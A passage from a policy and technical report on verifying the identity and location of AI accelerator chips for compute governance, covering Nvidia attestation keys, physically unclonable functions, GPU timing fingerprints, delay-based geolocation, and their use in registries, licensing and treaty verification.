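Nvidia's H100 works in much the same way from the verifier's side but stores its identity key permanently. According to Nvidia, each GPU has its own private key in its fuses, and the company keeps the matching public key to issue a certificate. Nertney (2023) adds in a company white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, that Nvidia destroys all copies of the private keys during manufacturing.

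The attestation process has several steps:

1. The verifier's software sends the GPU a new random number of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU puts this number in a report that also describes its firmware and configuration.
3. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it generates each time the chip fully resets. The fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. Nvidia's attestation service checks the signature, follows the certificates back to Nvidia, and checks that none has been revoked.
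5. The service compares the firmware details with the values it expects.

Users can also run the checks locally, although they may then miss a recent revocation. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical for a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, but doesn't specify how Blackwell stores its identity key.

Much of the H100's internal design is secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together a description by monitoring the GPU's communication with its drivers and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The paper reports that only one security processor on the chip can read the fused identity key. This is a sensible way to protect the key, but outsiders cannot inspect the firmware to confirm that it works as described.

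Ansari judges that commercial attestation of this kind still falls well short of a system that could resist a government with physical access to the chips. Nvidia designed its version mainly to protect cloud customers' data from whoever runs the server, whereas in compute governance the verifier needs protection from the chip's owner.

### What a PUF adds to a stored key

The clearest benefit of a PUF is that the chip doesn't store its key while the power is off. It stores only helper data and must be running to rebuild the key, whereas a fused key stays in the silicon for the chip's whole life.

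Deriving the key from the PUF leaves fewer opportunities to steal it but doesn't eliminate them, because the owner can switch the chip on at any time. In the Turin design, the root key exists only briefly during start-up, but the keys that sign later requests must stay available. A well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract secrets from a chip in its possession. Both Nvidia and the Turin team exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist.

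Vendors make stronger claims. Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* describes keys derived from SRAM as nearly impossible to extract, even with physical access to the chip. But Synopsys sells the technology, and the fact that no key is stored does not by itself justify so broad a claim.

A PUF can also keep the key secret from the manufacturer. Nertney says Nvidia destroys all copies, which implies that copies exist outside the chip for a time. A foreign government would have to take Nvidia's word that none survives. In the Turin design, the seed never leaves the device, and the manufacturer receives only the public key, the helper data and the list of comparisons to skip.

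This benefit comes mostly from generating the key inside the chip. A chip without a PUF could also generate its own random key and write it into its fuses without revealing it. In either case, the verifier has to trust that the manufacturer didn't build in a hidden way to read the secret. An open design, such as the hardware description published by Sisinni and colleagues, makes this easier to check, but an inspector would still need evidence that the finished chip matches the design.

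A secret key also doesn't stop the manufacturer from certifying a decoy. The manufacturer could make a new key, put it in another device and issue a valid certificate. A verifier can limit this risk by recording each chip's public key at enrolment and accepting only that key for the chip's registry entry, even if the manufacturer has certified others.

The PUF protects its own key but not the rest of the chip. Sisinni and colleagues write that any unauthorised change to the hardware would stop the device from rebuilding its key, but their method gives no reason to expect this when the change doesn't affect the PUF or start-up circuits. Unless the PUF extends into a protective enclosure, an owner could alter other parts of an accelerator and still pass the identity check.

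An owner might also exploit a software vulnerability to obtain signatures without ever learning the key. The start-up code can reject software without a valid signature, but it can't fix a vulnerability in software that the manufacturer has signed. The owner could also have a decoy forward the verifier's challenge to the genuine chip elsewhere and send back the genuine chip's signature. That signature would be valid, so only a check on the response time could reveal the deception.

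### Are PUFs in data-centre chips yet?

Commercial products already derive signing keys from PUFs. Synopsys reports that its SRAM PUFs are in more than 1.5 billion devices. Analog Devices' *ChipDNA Embedded Security PUF Technology* describes security chips that can use a PUF-derived key directly to sign messages.

There is much less public evidence of PUFs in AI accelerators. Egan describes an emerging role for PUFs in data centres but names no chip. Synopsys (2026) markets PUFs for AI chips, including those in data centres, but names no customer in its product description. Marvell, which makes data-centre chips, describes its research on PUFs and self-destructing keys without naming a product that uses them.

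The clearest named example is an older chip, Fungible's Data Processing Unit, which takes over system-management work from a server's main processor and is not an AI accelerator. Data Center Knowledge (2021) reported that Fungible used a PUF in the chip to stop attackers from swapping hardware in the data centre or the supply chain. This threat is much like the decoy problem in a chip registry.

Other documented data-centre designs rely on stored credentials. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says the company's BlueField-3 networking device receives a certificate during production and keeps it in write-protected memory. The description doesn't mention a PUF. Caliptra, an open security design for data-centre processors and GPUs, also stores its device secrets internally, according to Sisinni and colleagues. Ansari notes that some proposals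 for governance hardware recommend building on Caliptra. A regulator that wanted a PUF would therefore probably have to ask for one.

Some current accelerators may contain PUFs that aren't publicly documented, because manufacturers don't publish every security feature. But a verifier couldn't rely on such a PUF without measurements of its entropy, error rate and ageing. Adding a dedicated PUF would require a new chip design and wouldn't help identify accelerators already in use, whereas the natural differences between GPUs are present in every chip.

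## Can the natural differences between GPUs serve as the identity?

Software can tell two dozen GPUs of the same model apart by their natural differences, without new hardware. It is still unclear whether those differences can serve as a chip's identity, because nobody has shown that a GPU fingerprint lasts for years or that a decoy couldn't predict it. The most relevant proposal would use fingerprints instead of secret keys to check a chip's location.

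### How timing limits distance

In a delay-based location check, a trusted server whose location is known, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 100 × t kilometres away. This places the chip inside a circle around each landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

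In a detailed proposal published by IAPS in 2024, Brass and Aarne give the example of a landmark in Osaka that checks the location of a chip that should be in Japan. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, a signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka and can't be in China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.2 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. That limit is much larger than the real distance because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Both Japan and China fall within it, so the regulator can't rule out China and should investigate.

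An owner can easily delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. IAPS suggests treating any chip that replies after a strict cut-off as possibly being in a restricted place. A leased private fibre line would let a distant chip reply faster than it could over the ordinary internet, which undermines schemes that estimate distance from typical delays but not those that use a limit based on the speed of light in fibre. A radio or laser link might beat that limit. The verifier could rule that out by using the speed of light in a vacuum instead, but the circles of possible locations would then be so large that genuine chips might fail more than half the time.

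The landmarks are another weak point, because an adversary who takes control of one can report false times. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but fairly imprecise. Tokyo and Shanghai can be told apart, but Gdańsk, Poland, and Kaliningrad, Russia, would be hard to distinguish because they are only about 100 kilometres apart, which changes the signal's round-trip time by about a millisecond.

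The cost is low by industry standards. Avellar estimates under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, reportedly for Blackwell chips first.

All of this works only if the right chip replies. The IAPS proposal relies on a secret key in each chip, and Nvidia's fused keys could serve as these keys. But a decoy with a stolen copy of a chip's key would pass if it were close enough to the landmark.

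### Identical GPUs aren't quite identical

Researchers have explored using a GPU's own irregularities as a fingerprint for more than a decade. Li, Fu and Luo (2015) proposed turning manufacturing differences in a GPU into a string of bits that could form the basis of a PUF. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) searched ordinary computer parts for PUFs that nobody had designed into them. In *G-PUF*, Forlin, Husemann and colleagues later built a PUF from a GPU's error patterns using only software.

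Some of the most detailed measurements come from privacy research, which studies GPU fingerprints because websites can use them to track people. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page can identify a computer by its GPU. The page gives one of the GPU's processing units a slow calculation and the others a trivial one, so the total time depends mostly on that unit. It repeats this for different units, alone or in combination, and the resulting list of times is the fingerprint. The paper compares this method to an Arbiter PUF, since both rely on small differences in speed between parts that should be identical.

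The team trained a classifier on fingerprints from each machine in a group and then asked it which machine had produced a new one. The best result for some of the groups was:

| GPU | Machines | Accuracy of a random guess | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10% | 95.8% |
| Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10% | 93.0% |
| Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% |
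| Apple M1 | 4 | 25% | 73.1% |

To check that the fingerprint came from the GPU, Laor and colleagues swapped the hard drives of two of the Intel HD 2500 machines. The classifier still identified both correctly. They then swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, and each identification moved with its processor. A registry needs an identity that stays with the chip, because one that stayed with the server would not reveal that someone had replaced the chip.

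The fingerprints were much less stable than a registry would need. When the team trained the classifier on the Intel HD 2500 machines and then restarted the machines, accuracy fell to 50.3%. Some machines' fingerprints stayed the same, while others' changed considerably at every restart. A Chrome update reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Temperatures between 26 °C and 37 °C made no difference, but data-centre GPUs get much hotter, and the team didn't test changes in voltage.

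Accuracy was also much lower among many devices. Laor and colleagues collected fingerprints from about 2,500 volunteers' computers over several months. The method identified the right device 5.4% of the time after one earlier visit and 9.2% after ten. A random guess would have been right about 0.05% of the time, so the fingerprint carried real information, but far too little to identify a device by itself. A verifier should do better than a web page because it can run software directly on the GPU and ask the owner to pause other work.

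The cause of the differences is uncertain. The experts who maintain the browser graphics standard agreed that the method can reveal manufacturing differences and suggested that it may pick up variations in power consumption or in how chips respond to heat. Only the manufacturers have the information needed to test either explanation.

Later methods used races instead of timing. In a prototype by Laor and colleagues, parts of the GPU compete for a shared lock, and the order in which they get it is the fingerprint. It identified the Intel HD 2500 machines with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren used a newer browser interface to race threads, the small tasks a GPU runs in parallel. On six identical machines with GTX 1650 GPUs, their method was 16 times as fast as the original and up to 1.5 times as accurate. They left the effect of time to future work. In *Unveiling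 Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (2025), Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz had threads race to increase a shared counter. Tee and Happel adapted this method for AI chips.

### Replacing the key with a fingerprint

In Tee and Happel's scheme, the verifier enrols each GPU before it goes on sale. It picks a set of random numbers, called seeds, runs the fingerprinting software with each one, and stores the results. After the sale, a landmark sends the GPU a seed it hasn't used before. The GPU runs the software and returns the fingerprint, and the verifier checks the fingerprint and how long it took to arrive.

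The race is between the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the parallel processors that do most of its work. An H200 has 132 of them. In each round, the seed determines which thread in each processor takes part and how long it waits before accessing the counter. The numbers the threads read from the counter show the order in which they reached it, and the results of many rounds form the fingerprint.

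A seed therefore plays the part of a challenge, and a fingerprint the part of a response:

| | Arbiter PUF | Tee and Happel's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a challenge that sets the switches | a seed that sets the threads and delays |
| Output | one bit | a long list of counter values |
| Where the race happens | a dedicated circuit | the GPU's ordinary processors |
| Time for one measurement | 50 nanoseconds in Lim's chips | about 2.9 seconds |
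| Published model of the race | a sum of 65 weights for 64 stages | none |

Tee and Happel set several requirements for such a function. Repeated fingerprints of one GPU must be closer to each other than to those of other GPUs. The function must run on GPUs as they are, without special measuring equipment or changes to manufacturing. There must be too many possible seeds for an owner to run them all in advance. The running time must be consistent, and the owner must not be able to shorten it. Nobody without live access to the chip should be able to produce its fingerprint in time, even with a copy of the software and other GPUs' results for the same seed.

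The requirement about seeds is easy to meet because each run is slow. One GPU would need almost 400 years to run every 32-bit seed, and the verifier could easily use longer seeds. Enrolment needs far fewer runs. At eight runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, running enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 100 minutes per GPU.

Enrolling GPUs that are already in use would be harder. The software would run on them, but because their owners would have possession of them, the verifier would need some other evidence that it was recording the right chip. An owner who enrolled a decoy would give it a valid identity from the start.

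### The test on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the software ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the enrolled record and the other two as later checks. They compared each check with every enrolled fingerprint for the same seed and attributed it to the GPU with the closest match. They measured closeness by adding up the differences between the numbers in the two fingerprints, without machine learning.

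With one run per check, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Most of a GPU's fingerprints were very similar, but occasionally one was quite different. Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100% (interval: 98.5% to 100%).

This is a good result for software on an unmodified data-centre GPU, but 24 GPUs are far fewer than a registry would have to cover. A registry has to tell apart the two GPUs in every possible pair, and 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, while a million would form about 500 billion. The confidence intervals don't show whether the method would work at that scale, because they seem to treat the runs as independent trials even though all the runs came from the same 24 chips. Tee and Happel expect that telling more GPUs apart would take more fingerprints at both enrolment and checking.

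A registry check must also be able to reject decoys. The test always matched a GPU to the closest of the 24 enrolled GPUs, so it would have matched an unenrolled decoy to one of them. A verifier needs a threshold beyond which it rejects a match, as with the Arbiter PUF, and needs to know how often it would then accept the wrong chip or reject the genuine one. Tee and Happel's measurements show good separation between GPUs, but they don't give those error rates.

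Even a small rate of false alarms would give inspectors more cases than they could follow up. If 1.5% of weekly checks were wrong (the upper end of the interval for paired runs), a registry of 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 wrong results a week. The owner of a diverted chip could also dismiss a genuine alarm as another error.

The test also does not show whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, ageing and changes in temperature. Tee and Happel suggest correcting for the changes or enrolling each GPU under several sets of conditions. Given what restarts did to the browser fingerprints, power cycles seem the most urgent to test, though the new software is quite different, so it may do better.

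### The fingerprint is slower than the signal

A fingerprint that takes 2.9 seconds to compute is poorly suited to a location check. If an owner moves a GPU 2,000 kilometres further from the landmark, the round trip over a direct fibre line takes 20 milliseconds longer, which is only 0.7% of the running time. If the running time naturally varies by that much, the verifier can't detect the move. The owner could also try to hide the move by making the software run 0.7% faster. Tee and Happel identify both problems and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to gain time. They report the average running time but not how much it varies, and they didn't test the full location check.

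A shorter fingerprint would help, because the same 20 milliseconds would be 13% of a 150-millisecond run like the browser prototype's and much harder to hide. But a shorter run collects less data, and accuracy on ten old Intel GPUs is weak evidence of accuracy on thousands of H200s.

### Nobody has tested prediction yet

The owner has the GPU and can run the software with as many seeds as time allows. A lockdown circuit can prevent this for an Arbiter PUF, but there is no obvious equivalent for a fingerprint produced by ordinary software on an ordinary processor. Its security therefore has to depend on how hard it is to predict the result for a new seed. Tee and Happel say they haven't shown that this is hard.

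Fingerprints do change with the seed. In a test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds each, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly further apart than fingerprints from the same seed. An owner therefore can't pass a new check by sending the answer to an old one. But the seed sets the threads and delays in the same way on every GPU, so part of the change may be common to all H200s, and anyone with another H200 could observe that part. The identity depends on the part specific to one chip, and the test doesn't show whether that part also changes unpredictably from seed to seed.

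As a further defence, Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting functions, so that a new one might still expose an owner who had learned to imitate all the known ones. This is sensible, but the verifier can only compare a fingerprint with one it has already recorded, so it would have to run its secret functions at enrolment, before the sale. Each function would stop being secret when the verifier first sent it to an owner. A function invented after the sale would be useless for GPUs already sold, unless the verifier could enrol them again under trusted conditions.

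### Maps of memory delays

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a different measurement for a related problem. A customer who rents a cloud GPU wants to know that it is the model they are paying for, that it is the same GPU as yesterday, and that it is where the provider says. The provider may be lying, much as a chip's owner may lie to a regulator. The paper's software measures how long each of the GPU's processors takes to reach different parts of memory. The resulting map of delays depends partly on where each processor sits on the chip.

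The map was very stable in their main test. They kept an Nvidia RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours and took a map about once a minute. The typical variation in a processor's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The GPU ran at about 62 °C, a more realistic temperature than in the browser experiments. But a six-hour run on one GPU doesn't test the effects of restarts, transport or ageing.

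To see whether the maps could tell GPUs apart, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. They matched each processor's pattern of delays, 358 in all, to the chip with the most similar pattern, and every match was correct. However, these are different products, with 170 and 188 processors and different amounts of memory, so counting the processors would have been enough to tell them apart. The result doesn't show that the maps can distinguish two RTX 5090s, which a registry would need. Alpay and Alpay leave that question to earlier research on other measurements.

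The maps are more convincing as a test of a GPU's model. An older V100 showed a single memory system. An H200's processors split into two groups of 66, each about 31 cycles slower to reach the other group's part of memory. The processors of a B200, which has two chips in one package, split into two groups of 74. A decoy of a cheaper model would have to imitate the right pattern as well as report the right model name. The test would therefore catch an owner who had replaced H200s with an older model, but not one who had substituted another H200.

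Alpay and Alpay used public measurement servers as landmarks to check a GPU's location. In a first test, with a GPU in Sofia, the nearest useful landmark only limited the distance to 3,168 kilometres, so they could rule out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For a B200, 169 landmarks got a reply, and Alpay and Alpay discarded one whose reply was impossibly fast for its recorded position. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 alternative sites. A V100 with fewer landmarks nearby was placed within 270 kilometres.

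The link between location and identity is weaker than these distances suggest. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map prevents an owner from using a distant proxy, because the proxy's GPU would have a different map. But in the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the server, not from the GPU. The timing shows where that port is, and the map shows which GPU ran the software. A certificate links the two records with a hash, which reveals later changes to either one but doesn't show that the GPU was near the port. Tee and Happel avoid this gap by timing the fingerprint itself, which is why its running time matters so much.

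Alpay and Alpay also list replay as a threat, since a provider might send evidence from another machine, but they report no test of it or of whether anyone could predict a map. The map is useful mainly because it looks the same every time, and it has no equivalent of a seed to vary the check, so a provider that had recorded it once would know what the next check should find. This makes the map closer to a serial number than to a challenge-response check, although nobody has to write it into the chip. Alpay and Alpay say that their method isn't tamper-proof, and that attestation with a manufacturer's key is stronger where the hardware supports it.

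### Do the Arbiter PUF results carry over?

With a seeded fingerprint, as with an Arbiter PUF, a verifier needs to know how much the results an observer has already seen reveal about the next one. The Arbiter PUF formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that delays vary independently and add up in a known way. No published model of this kind exists for the race inside a GPU. The 132 processors compete for the same counter, so one processor's delay can change another's place in the queue, and much of the design is secret. Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error rather than from an understanding of the chip's internals.

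The number of challenge-response pairs needed to predict an Arbiter PUF's responses therefore can't be used to estimate how many a GPU would require. The outcome of a GPU's race could be much harder to predict because its parts interact in complicated ways. It could also be easier, if a few stable features of each chip account for most of the difference between fingerprints. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence of security because the method is only months old, and even the interpose PUF was broken after about two years.

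Some lessons from the Arbiter PUF apply to GPUs too, because they don't depend on its circuit. A huge number of possible inputs doesn't guarantee unpredictable outputs, since every seed reuses the same processors and connections. Telling chips apart reliably doesn't show that their outputs are unpredictable either. Tee and Happel's accuracy figures measure uniqueness and reliability, and an easily predicted fingerprint could have scored just as well.

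Researchers could still estimate the dependence between seeds without a formula. They would run many seeds on many GPUs, remove whatever all the GPUs have in common, and measure how closely a GPU's remaining pattern for one seed matches its pattern for another. A strong match would be a clear sign of dependence, but a weak one would not rule it out, because an observer with thousands of results might find a relationship that pairwise comparisons miss. Tee and Happel expect that establishing security will take several rounds of red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help greatly. Manufacturers hold most of that knowledge, so a test without their engineers could miss weaknesses that a well-informed adversary would find.

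## Which governance uses and adversaries could a PUF identity cope with?

A secret key derived from a PUF could probably support a chip registry or a location check when the adversaries are companies or smugglers, especially if inspectors sometimes examine the chips. It would be much weaker against a government that doesn't mind being detected, or one that made the chips itself. A plain Arbiter PUF is a poor choice even against companies and smugglers, because the chip's owner can learn to predict its responses without leaving a mark on the chip.

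### PUFs in governance proposals

PUFs get only brief mentions in governance proposals. Ansari's survey mentions them under only one of its 20 mechanisms, chip registries, and takes the idea from a 2025 paper by Arslan, who cautioned that PUFs' security and feasibility needed more research. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes security modules and tamper-resistant enclosures among the hardware features that governance mechanisms would rely on, but doesn't list PUFs. Proposals usually assume that each chip will hold a secret key but don't specify where that key comes from.

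No governance proposal seems to call for an Arbiter PUF, so its leaks don't undermine any existing plan. But they matter to anyone who reads "PUF" in a proposal and picks the Arbiter PUF because it is the best-known design.

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a different kind of PUF, which uses the manufacturing differences in an enclosure around the chip. It is one of several ideas for further research that they list after a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The enclosure would work like this:

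1. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures the enclosure and turns its irregularities into a key.
2. The key decrypts the secrets stored inside, which could include the chip's identity key.
3. If someone has cut or drilled the enclosure, the measurements change, the circuit derives the wrong key, and the secrets stay encrypted.
4. While the device runs, the same circuit keeps watching the enclosure. If it detects an intrusion, it deletes the key and everything it has decrypted.

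Ordinary tamper sensors stop working when they lose power, so they would need a battery even during shipping. A PUF enclosure needs no battery, because its key doesn't exist as data until the circuit measures the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues contrast this with SRAM PUFs, which neither protect the rest of the chip from tampering nor allow battery-free protection. The Turin design has the same limitation, and an enclosure would remove much of it.

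Nobody has shown that such an enclosure works for AI accelerators. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Operators also need to open servers to replace failed parts. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose nearly three chips a day to false alarms.

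### How much each use demands

The four main uses differ in how often the verifier checks a chip and in what it loses by accepting a decoy:

| Use | When the verifier checks | Who has the chip | Cost of accepting one decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | at sales and audits | a customer, often after several resales | a missing chip stays on the register |
| Location check | periodically, from several landmarks | a customer abroad | a diverted chip escapes notice until a later check |
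| Licensing | whenever a licence runs out | possibly a smuggler | a diverted chip works for another licence period |
| Treaty verification | for years, alongside inspections | a rival government | one chip is free for secret work |

The last column covers a single chip. An attacker who needs weeks in a laboratory for each chip can do only limited damage in any of these uses, but one with an easy method that works on every chip can defeat them all.

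A registry is the least demanding use. TNW (2024) reported a proposal in which regular audits keep the registry accurate. If an auditor tests each chip on site once a year, even a PUF design with few safe challenge-response pairs could last for the chip's working life.

But an audit shows only that the chip was there on the day of the visit. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Those chips were genuine, so they would have passed any identity test at the time. A PUF could have exposed the dummy servers that US prosecutors described in March 2026, but it would have helped in Malaysia only if someone had tested the chips again later. Rehman similarly criticises the Chip Security Act, which lists "periodic" audits as an option. Inspectors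 of nuclear sites arrive at random or at short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

Location checks happen much more often. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many landmarks so that an owner can't consistently fake one location. If each landmark sends its own challenge, a PUF's supply of pairs runs out quickly. The eight-chain XOR PUF that could support 150 checks under the lockdown protocol would last about seven months if five landmarks each checked it weekly. A key has no such limit, as long as the owner can't read it. Some operators also disconnect their data centres from the internet for security, which leaves landmarks no ordinary way to reach the chips.

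In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence permits a certain amount of computing, and the chip slows down or stops once it has used that amount. Each licence names one chip's ID number, and the chip checks that the number matches its own before accepting the licence. The number doesn't have to be secret, but the owner must not be able to change it. Otherwise, an owner could give 1,000 chips the same number and use one licence for all of them. A PUF adds little here, since a number stored in fuses is already hard to rewrite.

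A secret identity matters to the licensing authority, which has to know which chip is requesting authorisation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each of which enables the logic around it only if it has received recent authorisation. According to Ansari, the circuits generate random numbers for these requests so that an owner can't reuse an old approval. The authority still can't tell from those numbers whether a request came from a registered data centre or a smuggler's warehouse. The chip could sign the request with its identity key to solve this.

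Petrie's design makes the chip stop by default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. This is an advantage over a registry, since a smuggler who hides a chip from the authority also loses the use of it. However, a false rejection can halt legitimate work. At the rate of one in a million that Yu and colleagues aimed for, weekly renewals for 100,000 chips would wrongly stop one chip about every ten weeks. That seems tolerable, but the rate would have to hold in hot, busy servers and as the chips aged.

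Treaty verification makes the heaviest demands, partly because the party holding the chips would be a government, with far more resources than a smuggler. Ansari compares a chip registry to the accounting that international inspectors use for nuclear material, and rates registries as a good fit for treaties. The comparison has limits, because nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, while a chip in a suitcase looks like any other electronics.

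On the other hand, a treaty verifier doesn't need to be right about every chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers train on large numbers of advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A rival that hid 100 chips would gain little. How sure a verifier has to be is partly a political matter, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, treats it as one of the choices states would have to make.

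### Attackers who fear detection

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues quote, describes three settings in which a chip's protections have to work. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal and don't care whether they are discovered.

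Ansari sorts attackers by what they are able to do:

- Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in software and firmware. Existing protections, such as signed firmware, can in principle stop them.
- Well-resourced criminals and other non-state groups can buy equipment that infers a chip's secrets from its power use, or that disturbs its voltage to make a security check fail.
- Governments can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam.

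An adversary's technical ability doesn't always match its willingness to risk being caught or damaging the chip. A government that has signed a treaty may have excellent laboratories but want to preserve the treaty, so it would need to keep any attack covert. A buyer in a restricted country who already has a smuggled chip may have only modest equipment but nothing to lose by damaging the chip. However, the company that left a decoy in the chip's place has a lot to lose, and it has to keep passing the checks.

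Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Governments could attack individual chips, but opening and probing thousands of them would be too expensive to be plausible. For firms and criminals, tampering would only have to cost more than compliance. For governments, it would only have to leave evidence that an inspector could find. CNAS also considers tamper-evident chips a relatively feasible next step, and says they may be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

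Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner had tampered with a tenth of the chips in a data centre, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the owner had tampered with only one in 100, the inspector would need to examine about 300 for a similar chance. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the chips and that the tampering is visible.

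The second condition is a serious problem for the Arbiter PUF. Modelling one doesn't damage the chip, so an inspector would find nothing wrong. Modelling is also cheap enough to repeat on thousands of chips, whereas Ansari's argument depends on attacks being expensive for each chip.

The types of identity compare as follows:

| Identity | What an attacker needs from each chip | Would an inspector notice? |
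|---|---|---|
| Serial number | one reading | no |
| Plain Arbiter PUF | a few thousand responses | no |
| GPU fingerprint | unknown, because nobody has tested prediction | probably not |
| Fused or PUF-derived key | the key, usually through laboratory work | often, but not always |
| Key inside a PUF enclosure | a way in that doesn't disturb the enclosure | probably, if the enclosure works |

Keys do better than responses or fingerprints, but an attacker can sometimes learn a key by measuring a chip's power use from outside, which may also leave no trace. A designer who relies on tamper evidence therefore has to block such leaks separately. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that attacks on hardware are getting easier in some respects, because electron microscopes and ion beams are becoming cheaper and machine learning is improving the analysis of leaked signals.

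Tamper evidence is of little use against an openly hostile attacker, who doesn't mind leaving it. The verifier might still notice that chips had disappeared or stopped replying, but it could not rely on the identity to keep working. There is no strong public evidence that any of the PUFs described so far would survive an attack by a determined government laboratory.

Short product lives help somewhat. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two. With each new generation, the manufacturer can fix known flaws in a particular circuit or its firmware, and attackers then have to start again. This wouldn't help a manufacturer that kept using Arbiter PUFs, because the same modelling methods would work on the new chips.

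### What a genuine identity leaves unproved

The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use hardware for verification: controlling the movement of AI chips and modifying their design. Identity contributes directly to the first. It is only a starting point for monitoring what chips do, which also requires other mechanisms.

A valid response doesn't show where the chip is, because a decoy can forward the challenge to it. Only the timing can reveal that.

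A PUF identity also does not show what the chip is computing. To count the chip's operations, designers would have to give it a trustworthy meter. The chip could then sign the meter's readings with its identity key to prove they came from that chip. But if the owner had tampered with the meter, the chip would still sign the wrong readings.

Even accurate readings from every chip might not reveal a large training run. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, the developer could have presented this as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. To detect this, a verifier would need to know which chips were working together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a proposal for chips to check the identities of the chips they connect to, and refuse to exchange data with more than a permitted number. This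 scheme would need both chip identities and a tamper-resistant circuit to enforce the limit.

A PUF also identifies only the chip it is in, so it can't show whether the parts around that chip have been changed. Reports in 2023 described assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they compare identifiers and don't work in a new combination. A PUF in the main processor could provide one of those identifiers, but the memory and other components would need their own.

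Finally, a registry can't reveal chips that never entered it. A country could pass every identity check on 100,000 declared chips while running another 100,000 in secret. Inspectors would need production records, satellite images, electricity data or intelligence to find the undeclared chips.

### Who enrols the chips and keeps the records?

The manufacturer is the obvious party to enrol a chip, because it has the chip before anybody else can tamper with it. This may be good enough for export controls, since the United States can inspect American manufacturers and punish false records. But manufacturers earn money from sales that the checks might block, so a regulator would have reason to enrol a random sample of chips itself and compare the results.

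Others have to trust the record's keeper more if the record is a secret table of responses than if it is a list of public keys, especially in a dispute. Anyone with a chip's public key can confirm that the chip's signature on a challenge is valid. But if a verifier with a secret table says that a chip gave the wrong response, the owner has to trust the verifier about what the right one was.

The verifier could reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the table at enrolment, much like the one proposed for TSMC's list of chip IDs. It could later reveal the disputed entry and prove that the entry hadn't changed since enrolment, though not that it was correct in the first place.

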